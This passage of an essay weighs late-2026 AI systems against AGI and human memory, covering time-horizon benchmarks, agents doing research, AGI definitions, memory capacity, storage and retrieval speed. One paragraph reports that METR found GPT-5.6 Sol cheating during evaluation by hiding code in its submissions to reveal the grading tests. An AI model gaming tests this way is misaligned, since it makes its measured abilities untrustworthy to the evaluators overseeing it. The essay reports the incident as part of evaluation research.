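Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β measures how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50 per cent horizon of about 12 hours and an 80 per cent horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which takes the figures from METR's data. These horizons imply a β of about 0.6, so the model would complete about 95 per cent of tasks that take a person five minutes and about a third of those that take a 40-hour week.

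The gap between the two horizons matters when comparing AI systems with skilled workers, because an employee who failed half of all assignments would not usually count as competent. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50 per cent horizon rose from about 5 hours to 12, but the 80 per cent horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. Both changes are within the margin of error. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 is about 5 to 61 hours at 50 per cent success, and 27 to 170 minutes at 80 per cent.

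The trend in the 50 per cent horizon is clearer than any single value. METR (2026) estimated in January that the horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* later put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it had.

Cheating made later measurements even harder. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. This showed some skill, but not the skill that the task was meant to measure. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on whether it counted such attempts as successes or failures.

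OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer through the programs and windows that people use. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent at about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 per cent at about 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures are good evidence that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol, but they do not establish that it finishes 72.6 per cent of tasks, because the scores may include credit for partly finished ones. A model that completed nine of the ten steps in every task would score 90 per cent with partial credit and zero if only finished tasks counted. The figures also do not show how many tasks an experienced office worker would finish under the same rules.

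### Research questions without an answer key

Tests that a program can grade leave out much of what skilled people do. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried to measure some of it in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other how to detect changes to a model's data. An AI agent, a model that can take a series of actions on a computer, worked on each question for six days. It ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had $3,000 for model use, rented processors for experiments, and full web access. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

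Both authors rejected the agents' work, scoring it 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering. They also reviewed the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. Before the test, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a question about this had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled those of the human researchers.

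Their research judgment was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak experiments. Both also finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Automated reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called one conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

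The experiment covered only two papers, so it cannot show how often agents would fail at research in general. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The human researchers had also spent months on their questions, but the agents left time and money unused, so a shortage of either is unlikely to explain their failures. Another run on one of the papers, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, produced nearly all of the same failures. Both models are older than Astra, so a newer one might do better.

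Results from November 2026 suggest that models still struggle with tasks that a program cannot grade. METR added longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Progress remained exponential on tasks that a program can grade.

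Companies' own records also give lower figures than benchmarks do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its researchers' tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. METR's curve implies that Opus 4.6 would have completed roughly 60 per cent of METR's four-to-eight-hour tasks in February. The writer Ramez Naam argues from such differences, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that benchmarks select for tidy tasks and greatly overstate what AI can do in real work.

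Naam is probably right about the selection, though the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. They come from different models and different ways of estimating human time, and a task at OpenAI may depend on knowledge that an employee has and an agent lacks. Success also varied with the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of OpenAI's tasks in monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of its tasks in writing code for the systems that run its models. Agents also improved rapidly on real work, and their success rate on the longer tasks more than doubled in seven months.

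### Scoring human abilities one by one

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It tests separately for the abilities that psychologists measure in people, whereas benchmarks usually measure finished work, which a machine may produce by relying on its strengths. The paper derives ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a standard classification of human mental abilities. An AI can score up to 10 points on each, for a maximum of 100. The paper divides each ability into narrower ones and gives example tasks for them, many adapted from tests for people.

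| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

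Both models scored zero for storing memories because neither could retain new information from its experience, such as the plot of a film a user had shown it the previous weekend. Both could fluently produce ideas and words from what they had learned in training, but their scores for retrieving memories were low because they often stated falsehoods as facts, and neither got any points for avoiding this.

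A score of 100 represents someone who has mastered every ability on the list, and many well-educated adults would presumably score less, so GPT-5's total doesn't mean that it had 57 per cent of a typical person's intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the equal weights are a choice. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that a system could earn 9 points for speed and none for storing memories, as if speed could make up for memory. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that an AI with 90 points and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and recommend reporting the whole profile.

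*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) recalculates the same results so that strengths cannot cancel out weaknesses. For GPT-5's working memory, the four component scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50 out of 100. Their ordinary average is about 44, but their geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, is only about 2, even with a tiny number in place of the zero. The geometric mean is a better measure for jobs that need every ability at once, but it is too severe for jobs that need only some of them.

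These scores are a year old, and parts of the profile have almost certainly changed. GPT-5 got no points for adaptation, which the test measures by having the player infer a hidden rule from feedback on each move. Astra needed much the same ability to get its results on ARC-AGI-3. Models' strengths also differ. In Epoch AI's indices, Astra holds the record in mathematics but trails Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering, as Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

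### Whether AGI already exists

In February 2026, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues at the University of California San Diego argued in a Comment in *Nature* that language models were already AGI. According to Erika Johnson's summary for the university, they reason that no person knows everything or can do every task, so it is unreasonable to demand this of a machine. They judge machines as people judge one another, by increasingly demanding levels of evidence. The first level is ordinary literacy and conversation. In a 2025 Turing test, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. The second level includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields and competent practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary discoveries. They hold that the best models have reached the first two levels, and that most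 people don't reach the third either.

Chen and his co-authors also answer the objection that models make things up. They point out that people have false memories and biases, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was more tentative at Astra's launch in September, saying that people might later date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

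Gary Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that even strong results on many benchmarks do not establish general intelligence. He cites studies in which AI could reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in typical occupations, and a forecast that it would raise productivity by no more than 0.66 per cent over ten years. The task studies are directly relevant, but they date from 2023, before models could work for hours on their own. The productivity forecast is weaker evidence, because the economic effect of a capable machine also depends on its price, on regulation and on how quickly firms reorganise.

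ARC Prize is also cautious, though Astra had surpassed its human baseline. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated after Astra's result that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". It reasons that the games do not represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

Much of this dispute is about definitions. Chen and his co-authors ask whether a machine has the flexible competence of an individual person. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A model could easily meet the first standard but not the second. Other critics define intelligence as something internal. Tech Policy Press' *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* describes it as an inner state that makes discernment possible, and no behavioural test could establish to everyone's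 satisfaction that a machine has such a state. That objection doesn't affect the claim that human-level machine intelligence is physically possible.

The choice of definition can have practical consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that, under an October 2025 agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI, an expert panel must verify any declaration by OpenAI that it has reached AGI. The panel will have to choose a standard before it can use any test result.

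Other disagreements are about which abilities AI systems lack, and would remain even if everyone used the same definition. Both the rejected research papers and METR's November tests showed the clearest shortfall, which is poor judgment in open-ended work. Systems that get better at hard problems have not reliably improved in this respect. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra that month, its researcher Noam Brown said that the model surpassed top human intelligence in some domains. The blogger TheZvi, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, agreed that it could solve extremely hard problems, but complained that it struggled to work out what its users wanted.

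The AI systems of late 2026 probably fall short of AGI when measured against a typical skilled adult, though not by much under some ways of counting tasks. They would come closer if most skilled work were well-specified problems, but nobody has measured how much of it is. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know the share even for AI research.

Present AI systems lack lasting memory, though how much this matters depends partly on how intelligence is defined. People with severe amnesia can still converse and reason, which supports the view that general intelligence does not require lasting memory. But few of them could learn a new profession, and skilled workers are expected to improve with experience. Developers partly compensate by giving models very long context windows or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues consider these to be workarounds that scale poorly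 to weeks of accumulated experience. They suggest that a machine could instead have a module that keeps adjusting its weights as it works.

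## How much a machine could store, and how exactly

Part of the superiority claim is that a machine could store nearly everything and keep it exactly. Quantity and exactness need separate tests, because a memory can have either without the other. No memory can be unlimited, because the Bekenstein bound caps how much information any object can hold. *Computational capacity of the universe* puts the total for all the matter in the universe at about 10⁹⁰ bits. "Near-unlimited" can therefore only mean far more than a person has, or more than a machine would need for its work.

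### What people remember

Estimates of human memory run from about 10⁹ bits, or 125 megabytes, to more than 10¹⁵ bits, mainly because researchers count different things.

The lowest of these figures comes from the psychologist Thomas Landauer, who counted only what people could show they had learned. *How Much Do People Remember?* (Landauer 1986) uses several methods, and *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle 1988) explains the main one. Landauer took experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, then took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were multiple choice, so even a vague memory helped. People who had never seen the material often took the same test, which showed how many questions could be answered correctly by guessing. Landauer divided the information people retained by the time they had spent studying, and got about two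 bits per second for every kind of material. Eighty years of 16-hour days at that rate would give 3.4 × 10⁹ bits, without subtracting anything forgotten.

Landauer's method leaves out some of what people learn, such as how to ride a bicycle. Language, at least, seems to need little storage. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, estimate that an adult's knowledge of English comes to about 12.5 million bits. Nearly all of it is the meanings of some 40,000 words and idioms, at 300 bits each. Their highest estimate, 41 million bits, is only 4 per cent of Landauer's total.

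Byrnes reached a higher figure in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* by comparing people with language models. He guessed that at least a tenth of the cortex holds the kind of knowledge a 2022 language model had, such as grammar and celebrity gossip, and that this knowledge would compress to about 10¹⁰ bits. The whole cortex would then hold up to 10¹¹ bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. To store that much in 25 years, a person would have to retain 100 bits every second, fifty times Landauer's rate.

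In 2024, Byrnes raised his upper limit to about 10¹² bits because of Kim Peek, an American who had reputedly memorised at least 9,000 books almost word for word. Byrnes thinks their text might compress to 3 gigabytes. If the reports about Peek are accurate, he remembered more than twenty times as much information from those books alone as Landauer estimated an adult remembers in total. Landauer's figure is therefore better read as an estimate of what ordinary people retain than of what a human brain can hold.

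### What synapses could hold

The highest of the serious estimates start from the brain's hardware. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured how precisely a brain sets the size of a synapse, which is closely related to its strength. In electron microscope images of a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, they looked for places where one axon had made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had received the same signals and the same responses from the receiving cell, so any difference in size shows how imprecise the process is.

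The paired synapses typically differed in size by only about 8 per cent, while the largest synapses in the block were 60 times the size of the smallest. Bartol and his co-authors calculated that 26 distinguishable sizes would fit into that range, each about a sixth larger than the one before. A synapse with 26 possible sizes can store about 4.7 bits, since 2 to the power of 4.7 is about 26. At that rate, the 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses in a human brain could store roughly 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 60 to 600 terabytes.

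The 4.7 bits rests on thin evidence, about 20 pairs of synapses in three rats. The standard for calling two neighbouring sizes distinguishable is also lenient, since an ideal observer need only assign a synapse to the right one 69 per cent of the time. A stricter threshold of 76 per cent lowers the result only slightly, to 23 sizes and 4.5 bits.

Even if 4.7 bits is right for every synapse, the total measures how much the synapses could store, not how much of that capacity holds something the person knows. Byrnes gives the example of a language model with 10¹¹ random weights that has trained on a single token, which has an enormous capacity but almost no knowledge. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* draws a related distinction between what an observer could read directly from the synapses and what a network of neurons can store and safely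 retrieve.

A brain may also need many synapses for each bit of knowledge. Synapses both store memories and do the brain's calculations, so a fact used in a thousand calculations might need a thousand synapses. In the visual cortex, hundreds of thousands of small patches probably each learn to detect edges separately, whereas an engineer could store the method once and apply it everywhere. If Byrnes's original estimate is right, the brain stores about a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

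The spare capacity may be useful. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have so much more capacity than their memories need. Byrnes suggests that a learner uses the extra room to keep track of many possible ideas about the world, most of them false, until evidence favours one. If either is right, a machine that learned as people do might need much more storage than the 10⁹ to 10¹² bits it would eventually know.

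| Estimate | Bits | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Mollica and Piantadosi | 10⁷ | an adult's knowledge of English |
| Landauer | 10⁹ | what people retain, judging by memory tests |
| Byrnes, as revised in 2024 | up to 10¹² | everything an adult has learned, after compression |
| Bartol and colleagues' 4.7 bits, times all synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ to 5 × 10¹⁵ | the settings that synapses could have |

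### How much detail survives

People can remember thousands of pictures in detail, though psychologists long suspected that they kept only the gist of each. Brady, Konkle and colleagues (2008), in *Visual long-term memory has a massive storage capacity for object details*, showed 14 people pictures of 2,500 objects, for three seconds each, over five and a half hours. The participants then saw pairs of pictures and had to pick the one they had seen before. They were right 92.5 per cent of the time when the other picture showed a different kind of object, 87.6 per cent when it showed another object of the same kind, such as a second teapot, and 87.2 per cent when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. They could not have known in advance which details would matter, so they must have remembered many of them.

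The same figures show how much detail people lose. If the participants guessed whenever they didn't remember the deciding detail, and half of those guesses were right, a score of 87.5 per cent means that they remembered it for 75 per cent of the pairs. A computer that had saved the images would have scored 100 per cent, whether it was tested the next day or ten years later.

Choosing between two pictures is also much easier than drawing one from memory. Brady and his co-authors warn that their result does not show that people have photographic memories, and *Keeping it real*, a review of research on visual memory, reports that other kinds of test have found a more modest capacity. Similar pictures also interfere with one another in human memory, whereas similar files on a computer do not. In *Conceptual Distinctiveness Supports Detailed Visual Long-Term Memory for Real-World Objects*, Konkle,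 Brady and colleagues showed people 2,800 pictures, and accuracy was 82 per cent for kinds of object with 16 examples each.

Brady and his co-authors calculate that a memory would need a code of at least 17.8 bits per picture to produce their results, or 44,500 bits (less than 6 kilobytes) for all 2,500 pictures. That is only enough to tell the pictures apart, not to describe what they look like, so the real memories must contain more. The image files, at perhaps 100 kilobytes each, would take up 250 megabytes, twice Landauer's estimate for a whole lifetime, but they include a great deal that a person would never use.

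### Files and weights

A computer can store information in files or, if it runs a neural network, in the network's weights. A file is an exact copy, so a book saved for ten years will still have every comma in place unless the hardware fails. Weights hold only what training has extracted from the data, and most of the original wording is lost.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much weights can hold. They trained small language models on random sequences, which have no pattern to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a set of 2,048. Specifying one token out of 2,048 takes 11 bits, so a sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The better a model predicts a sequence, the fewer bits anyone needs to write it down with the model's help, and the saving is what the model has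 memorised:

memorised bits = 704 × number of sequences − bits still needed with the model's help

As the researchers added sequences, the total a model memorised rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million weights, or parameters, stopped at about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Models with between 100,000 and 20 million weights memorised about 3.6 bits per weight. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits, so most of the added precision went unused.

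A trillion weights could memorise 450 gigabytes at 3.6 bits each. That is 3,600 times Landauer's estimate for a person and nearly four times Byrnes's revised ceiling. But the largest model behind the 3.6-bit figure had only 1/50,000 as many weights, and the figure depends on the test. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and found about 0.8 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) found at least 2 bits per weight for small sets of extra weights added to a finished model. At 0.8 to 4 bits per weight, a trillion weights would hold 100 to 500 gigabytes.

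Storing facts exactly takes much more space in a model's weights than in an ordinary file. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database. At 16 bits each, the weights would take up 2 terabytes. The database compresses to around 100 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap drive with every entry intact.

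A model trained on a large collection of real text cannot memorise nearly all of it. One version of Meta's Llama 3 has 8 billion weights and trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it could memorise about 2.9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 0.002 bits per token, so it has to keep patterns that apply to many sentences and drop most of what is peculiar to each one. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found that models trained on small collections of ordinary web text could recite passages from them. Models trained on large collections could complete passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had not seen, so they were predicting the words rather than remembering them. The researchers had removed duplicates from the training data. Text that appears there many times, such as a famous speech, is much more likely to be memorised word for word.

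Losing detail seems to help a model learn. A model's predictions of new text got worse as the amount of training text approached the model's capacity, then improved rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. This may be because a model without room to memorise each passage has to learn what the passages have in common. The result gives some support to Lawrence's argument that people form abstractions because so little information can pass in and out of their heads. A machine could have both abstraction and exact memory, because it can learn patterns in its weights and keep the original documents in files, though it would still have to find the right file. The weights are also a file, so a model can be copied exactly even though its knowledge of its training text is inexact.

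### Recording a whole life

Suppose a camera and microphone record everything a person sees and hears, at 10 megabits per second, which is enough for good high-definition video. Eighty years is about 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds, so the recording would contain

10⁷ bits per second × 2.5 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.5 × 10¹⁶ bits

or about 3.2 petabytes (3,200 terabytes). This is five to fifty times the capacity of the brain's synapses at 4.7 bits each, and 25 million times what Landauer thought an adult remembers. It would fill 106 hard drives of 30 terabytes. Large drives cost around $20 per terabyte in 2025, so one copy would have cost about $63,000, and at double that price it would cost $126,000. The owner would not have to pay all at once, since a year of recording takes up only 39 terabytes.

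The drives would store the recording without loss, but the recording would be incomplete, as any record of the world is. Uncompressed high-definition video at 30 frames per second takes about 1.5 gigabits per second, so recording at 10 megabits per second means discarding more than 99 per cent of the raw data, mostly detail that viewers would not miss. Keeping all of it would take about 470 petabytes and cost more than $9 million, and the camera would still not have captured anything behind it, or any smell or touch.

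Whether such storage is "near-unlimited" depends on what the machine is meant to store. In 2010, Google counted about 130 million different books. At a megabyte of plain text each, they would fit on five of the same drives. But recording the lives of all 8 billion people would produce more than 300 billion terabytes a year, roughly two hundred times the total capacity of the hard drives that manufacturers shipped annually in the mid-2020s, so a machine would have to store only a selection of events.

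### Keeping the copy exact

Digital storage is exact because it corrects the errors made by its imperfect parts. Many flash memory chips store four bits in a cell by setting its electric charge to one of 16 levels, fewer than the 26 synapse sizes that Bartol and his co-authors distinguished. Charge leaks away and neighbouring cells disturb one another, so a worn chip may misread one bit in a thousand. The drive corrects these errors with extra bits that it calculates from the data.

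The simplest error-correction scheme writes each bit three times and takes the majority. If each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, a given pair of copies will both be wrong one time in a million. There are three possible pairs, so the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Real drives use codes that leave far fewer errors and add much less to the size of the data.

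A few errors still get through. Makers of large hard drives typically specify no more than one unreadable block per 10¹⁵ bits read, so reading the whole life recording once might turn up 25 unreadable blocks of a few kilobytes each. A second copy on other drives would fix nearly all of them. If failures were independent, the chance that even one block was unreadable in both copies would be about one in a billion. Entire drives also fail. In large data centres, 1 or 2 per cent do so each year, so about one or two of the 106 drives would need replacing annually.

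However, copies often fail together, because a fire, a faulty software update or an intruder can destroy all of them at once. *Requirements for Digital Preservation Systems* recommends that archives run slowly on purpose, because a fast system tends to fail fast, especially under attack, and gradual failure leaves time for repairs. Keeping information safe for decades can therefore conflict with having all of it available immediately.

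Storage media also wear out. Manufacturers usually guarantee large hard drives for five years, a worn flash drive may lose data after some months without power, and archival tape lasts perhaps 30 years. Keeping a record for 80 years would mean copying it to new media many times and checking each copy for errors. In practice, "lossless" means that the owner can make errors as rare as she is willing to pay for, as long as someone, or the machine itself, keeps up the maintenance.

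Newer media take up much less space, but not always at a usable price:

| Medium | Space for one 3.2-petabyte copy | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hard drives of 30 terabytes | 40 litres | $63,000 (2025 prices) |
| Flash drives of 122 terabytes | 3 litres | $320,000 (2025 prices) |
| DNA | 15 milligrams | $11 trillion (2017 prices) |

The figures for DNA come from a 2017 paper by Yaniv Erlich and Dina Zielinski, who encoded about 2 megabytes of files in synthetic DNA, recovered them without error and showed that their method could reach 215 petabytes per gram. Making the DNA cost $7,000. Cold, dry DNA can last for thousands of years, but writing it is slow and would have to become more than a hundred million times cheaper to match hard drives.

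Storage prices also sometimes rise. Since late 2025, AI data centres have been buying memory faster than manufacturers can make it. Manufacturers have shifted production towards the fast memory that AI processors use, and the price of ordinary memory chips more than doubled within months. Flash and hard drives have also become more expensive. The shortage most affects a machine that must keep its knowledge in memory rather than on disk. Memory was already expensive before the shortage. At about $3 per gigabyte in mid-2025, enough ordinary memory chips to hold the life recording would have cost nearly $10 million.

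## How fast stored information can be found and used

The superiority claim also assumes that a machine could instantly retrieve anything it had stored. Retrieval can take three steps: reaching an item's location, working out which item to fetch, and using it in reasoning. Computers reach a known location millions of times faster than a person recalls a word. They can also find an item quickly if someone has organised the store for that kind of question. But present AI systems can still give the wrong answer when they have been given the right information.

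### Reaching a known location

The table gives approximate delays for reading one item when the computer already has its address. The B200 figures come from Chips and Cheese's *Nvidia’s B200*. The main memory figure comes from the same site's *Inside Nvidia GB10’s Memory Subsystem, from the CPU Side*, which tests a chip for small desktop computers. The transatlantic figure is the median round-trip time that Microsoft measured between its data centres in June 2025. The other figures are typical of current products.

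| Where the item is | Delay |
|---|---|
| On-chip memory beside a B200's arithmetic circuits, 256 kilobytes per group of circuits | 20 nanoseconds |
| On-chip memory that the whole B200 shares, 126 megabytes (nearer part) | 150 nanoseconds |
| Main memory of a small desktop computer, 128 gigabytes | 113 nanoseconds |
| Flash drive | 0.1 milliseconds |
| Hard drive | 12 milliseconds |
| Data centre across the Atlantic | 86 milliseconds, plus the delay of the drive there |
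| Tape in an archive | a minute or more |

The desktop's main memory responds faster than the B200's shared on-chip memory because designers of AI processors care more about bandwidth than latency. The B200 can read 21 terabytes per second from the nearer part of its shared on-chip memory.

People take about 0.6 seconds to start naming an object in a picture. In a 1966 experiment by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, people memorised up to six digits and then judged whether a given digit was among them. They took about 0.4 seconds, plus 0.04 seconds for each digit they had memorised. A computer can fetch data from its main memory about five million times faster than a person can start naming a picture, and even a request across the Atlantic takes a seventh as long as the person does. This comparison overstates the computer's advantage, because the person also has to recognise the object, find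 the word and begin to speak.

Short delays add up when each lookup depends on the result of the one before. A chain of 1,000 such lookups takes about a tenth of a millisecond in main memory, 12 seconds on a hard drive and 86 seconds across the Atlantic. Delays also grow when several parts of a computer request data at once. On the desktop chip, the delay for main memory rose from 113 nanoseconds to more than 350 when the graphics processor was reading 231 gigabytes per second.

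### Why larger stores are slower

A machine would avoid most of these delays if all its memory sat right beside its arithmetic circuits, but only a limited amount of memory fits within a given distance. On a flat chip that holds σ bytes per unit of area, the number of bytes within distance r is

N = πr²σ

A request has to travel to the memory and the answer has to travel back. If signals move at speed v, the time to reach the farthest byte is therefore at least

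t = 2r/v = (2/v) × √(N/πσ)

In a solid block, the number of bytes within distance r grows as r³, so the travel time grows as the cube root of the number of bytes stored. Storing a hundred times as much data at the same density makes the longest trip 10 times longer on a flat chip and 4.6 times longer in a block.

Suppose on-chip memory holds 4 megabytes per square millimetre, a realistic density, and signals travel at 10⁸ metres per second. A store of 100 megabytes takes up 25 square millimetres. If it is laid out as a disc with the processor in the middle, the farthest byte is 2.8 millimetres away and the round trip takes 0.056 nanoseconds, about a ninth of a tick of a 2-gigahertz clock. A store of 100 terabytes, or one byte for each of 10¹⁴ synapses, takes up 25 square metres. In the same layout, the farthest byte is 2.8 metres away and the round trip takes 56 nanoseconds, or 113 ticks.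 Stacking this memory in a ball, with one layer per millimetre, would cut the round trip to about 7 ticks, but the middle would be very hard to cool.

Measurements on chips show that reading data takes longer when it is stored farther away. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, found that a B200 GPU takes about 364 clock cycles to read from the nearer part of its shared on-chip memory and 725 to read from the farther part. Reading from main memory takes 552 cycles on the nearer side and 920 on the farther side, a difference of 67 per cent. On the H200, an earlier and smaller processor, the farther main memory took only 34 per cent longer to read than the nearer.

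Within a computer, though, most of the delay comes from queues, switches and the circuits that decode addresses. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) reports that on three processors, main memory took only about 2.1 times as long to respond as shared on-chip memory, although it holds hundreds of times as much. The square-root rule gives only the minimum travel time, which is a small part of the delay within a computer but most of it between continents. Microsoft's round trip between Virginia and the Netherlands takes 86 milliseconds, and light in a perfectly straight glass fibre would need more than 60, so better equipment could remove less than a third of the delay.

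No machine could reach everything in an enormous store equally fast. Designers keep copies of frequently used data close to the processor so that it can be reached quickly, but rarely used data still takes longer to reach.

### Finding an item without its address

A computer that doesn't have the address of a piece of information may have to search everything it has stored. Suppose someone wants to find one conversation in the recording of a whole life, which fills 106 hard drives. Each drive reads about 250 megabytes per second, so searching the recording would take 33 hours even with all the drives reading at once.

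An index makes such searches unnecessary. If a computer keeps a billion names in alphabetical order, it can look at the middle one, rule out the half that cannot contain the name it wants, and repeat. Thirty steps are enough, because 2 to the power of 30 is just over a billion. A hash table is faster still, because the computer calculates a record's address from the name, both when it stores the record and when it retrieves it. Search engines use an inverted index, which lists the documents that contain each word. To find pages about orchids and frost, the engine takes the lists for the two words and keeps the pages that appear on both.

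Someone has to build the index in advance, and it helps only with the kinds of question it was built for. Software could transcribe the life recording and index every spoken word, which would make it easy to find each mention of Lisbon. That index would be little help in finding when the person first seemed unhappy at work.

People find memories in a different way. If they checked the 40,000 words of their vocabulary at Sternberg's rate of 0.04 seconds each, finding one could take nearly half an hour. Instead, part of a memory brings back the rest, as when a few notes bring back a song. The physicist John Hopfield showed in 1982 how a network of simple neurons could do this. In his model, each neuron is in the state +1 or −1, and a memory is a pattern of states across the whole network. The connection between neurons i and j has the strength

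wᵢⱼ = sum of xᵢxⱼ over all stored patterns

where xᵢ is the state of neuron i in a pattern. The network starts from an incomplete or partly wrong pattern. Each neuron then adds up the states of the others, multiplied by the strengths of their connections to it, and switches to +1 if the total is positive or −1 if it is negative. Suppose four neurons have stored only the pattern (+1, −1, +1, −1), and the cue is (+1, −1, +1, +1), with the last state wrong. The last neuron receives −1 from each of the other three, a total of −3, so it switches to −1 and completes the memory.

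Every connection in such a network holds a trace of every memory, so memories interfere with one another. With random patterns, recall breaks down when the network stores more than about 0.14 patterns per neuron, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. The hippocampus may work in a similar way. In 2002, Kazu Nakazawa and colleagues disabled one type of receptor in a part of the mouse hippocampus where neurons connect heavily to one another. The mice could still find a hidden platform in a pool with all four usual landmarks visible, but they did badly when only one remained.

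### Searching by meaning

Computers can also search by content. A neural network called an embedding model turns each document into a vector, a list of perhaps 1,000 numbers, so that documents with similar meanings get similar vectors. It also turns the question into a vector, and the computer returns the documents whose vectors match it best. A search for "car repair" can find a page about fixing automobiles. The computer usually measures the match with the dot product, multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding the results. If the question's vector is (0.8, 0.6), a document with the vector (0.6, 0.8) scores 0.96 and one with (0.6, −0.8) scores zero. To save time, large systems compare the question with only a small fraction of the vectors, so they sometimes miss the best match.

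Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved that giving each document a single vector limits which sets of documents a search can return. Suppose there are n documents, and each question should return some set of k of them. If every possible set is the right answer to some question, and the right documents must always outscore the rest by at least 2γ, then

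C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n, and d is how many numbers each vector has. The vectors all have length 1. Questions with different right answers need vectors at least 2γ apart, and only so many points that far apart fit into d dimensions.

With γ at 0.1, the vectors would need at least 3,296 numbers to return any set of 1,000 documents from a million, and at least 6,177 from a billion. The largest embeddings in research have around 4,096 numbers, and most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000. But few people would ever want most of these sets, so the theorem alone does not show how often a real search would fail.

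Weller and colleagues therefore built a simple test called LIMIT, with 50,000 invented profiles listing what people like and 1,000 questions of the form "Who likes apples?", each with exactly two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to place even 20 per cent of the right profiles in their top 100 results. In a smaller version with only 46 profiles, the best model placed fewer than 60 per cent of the right ones in its top two.

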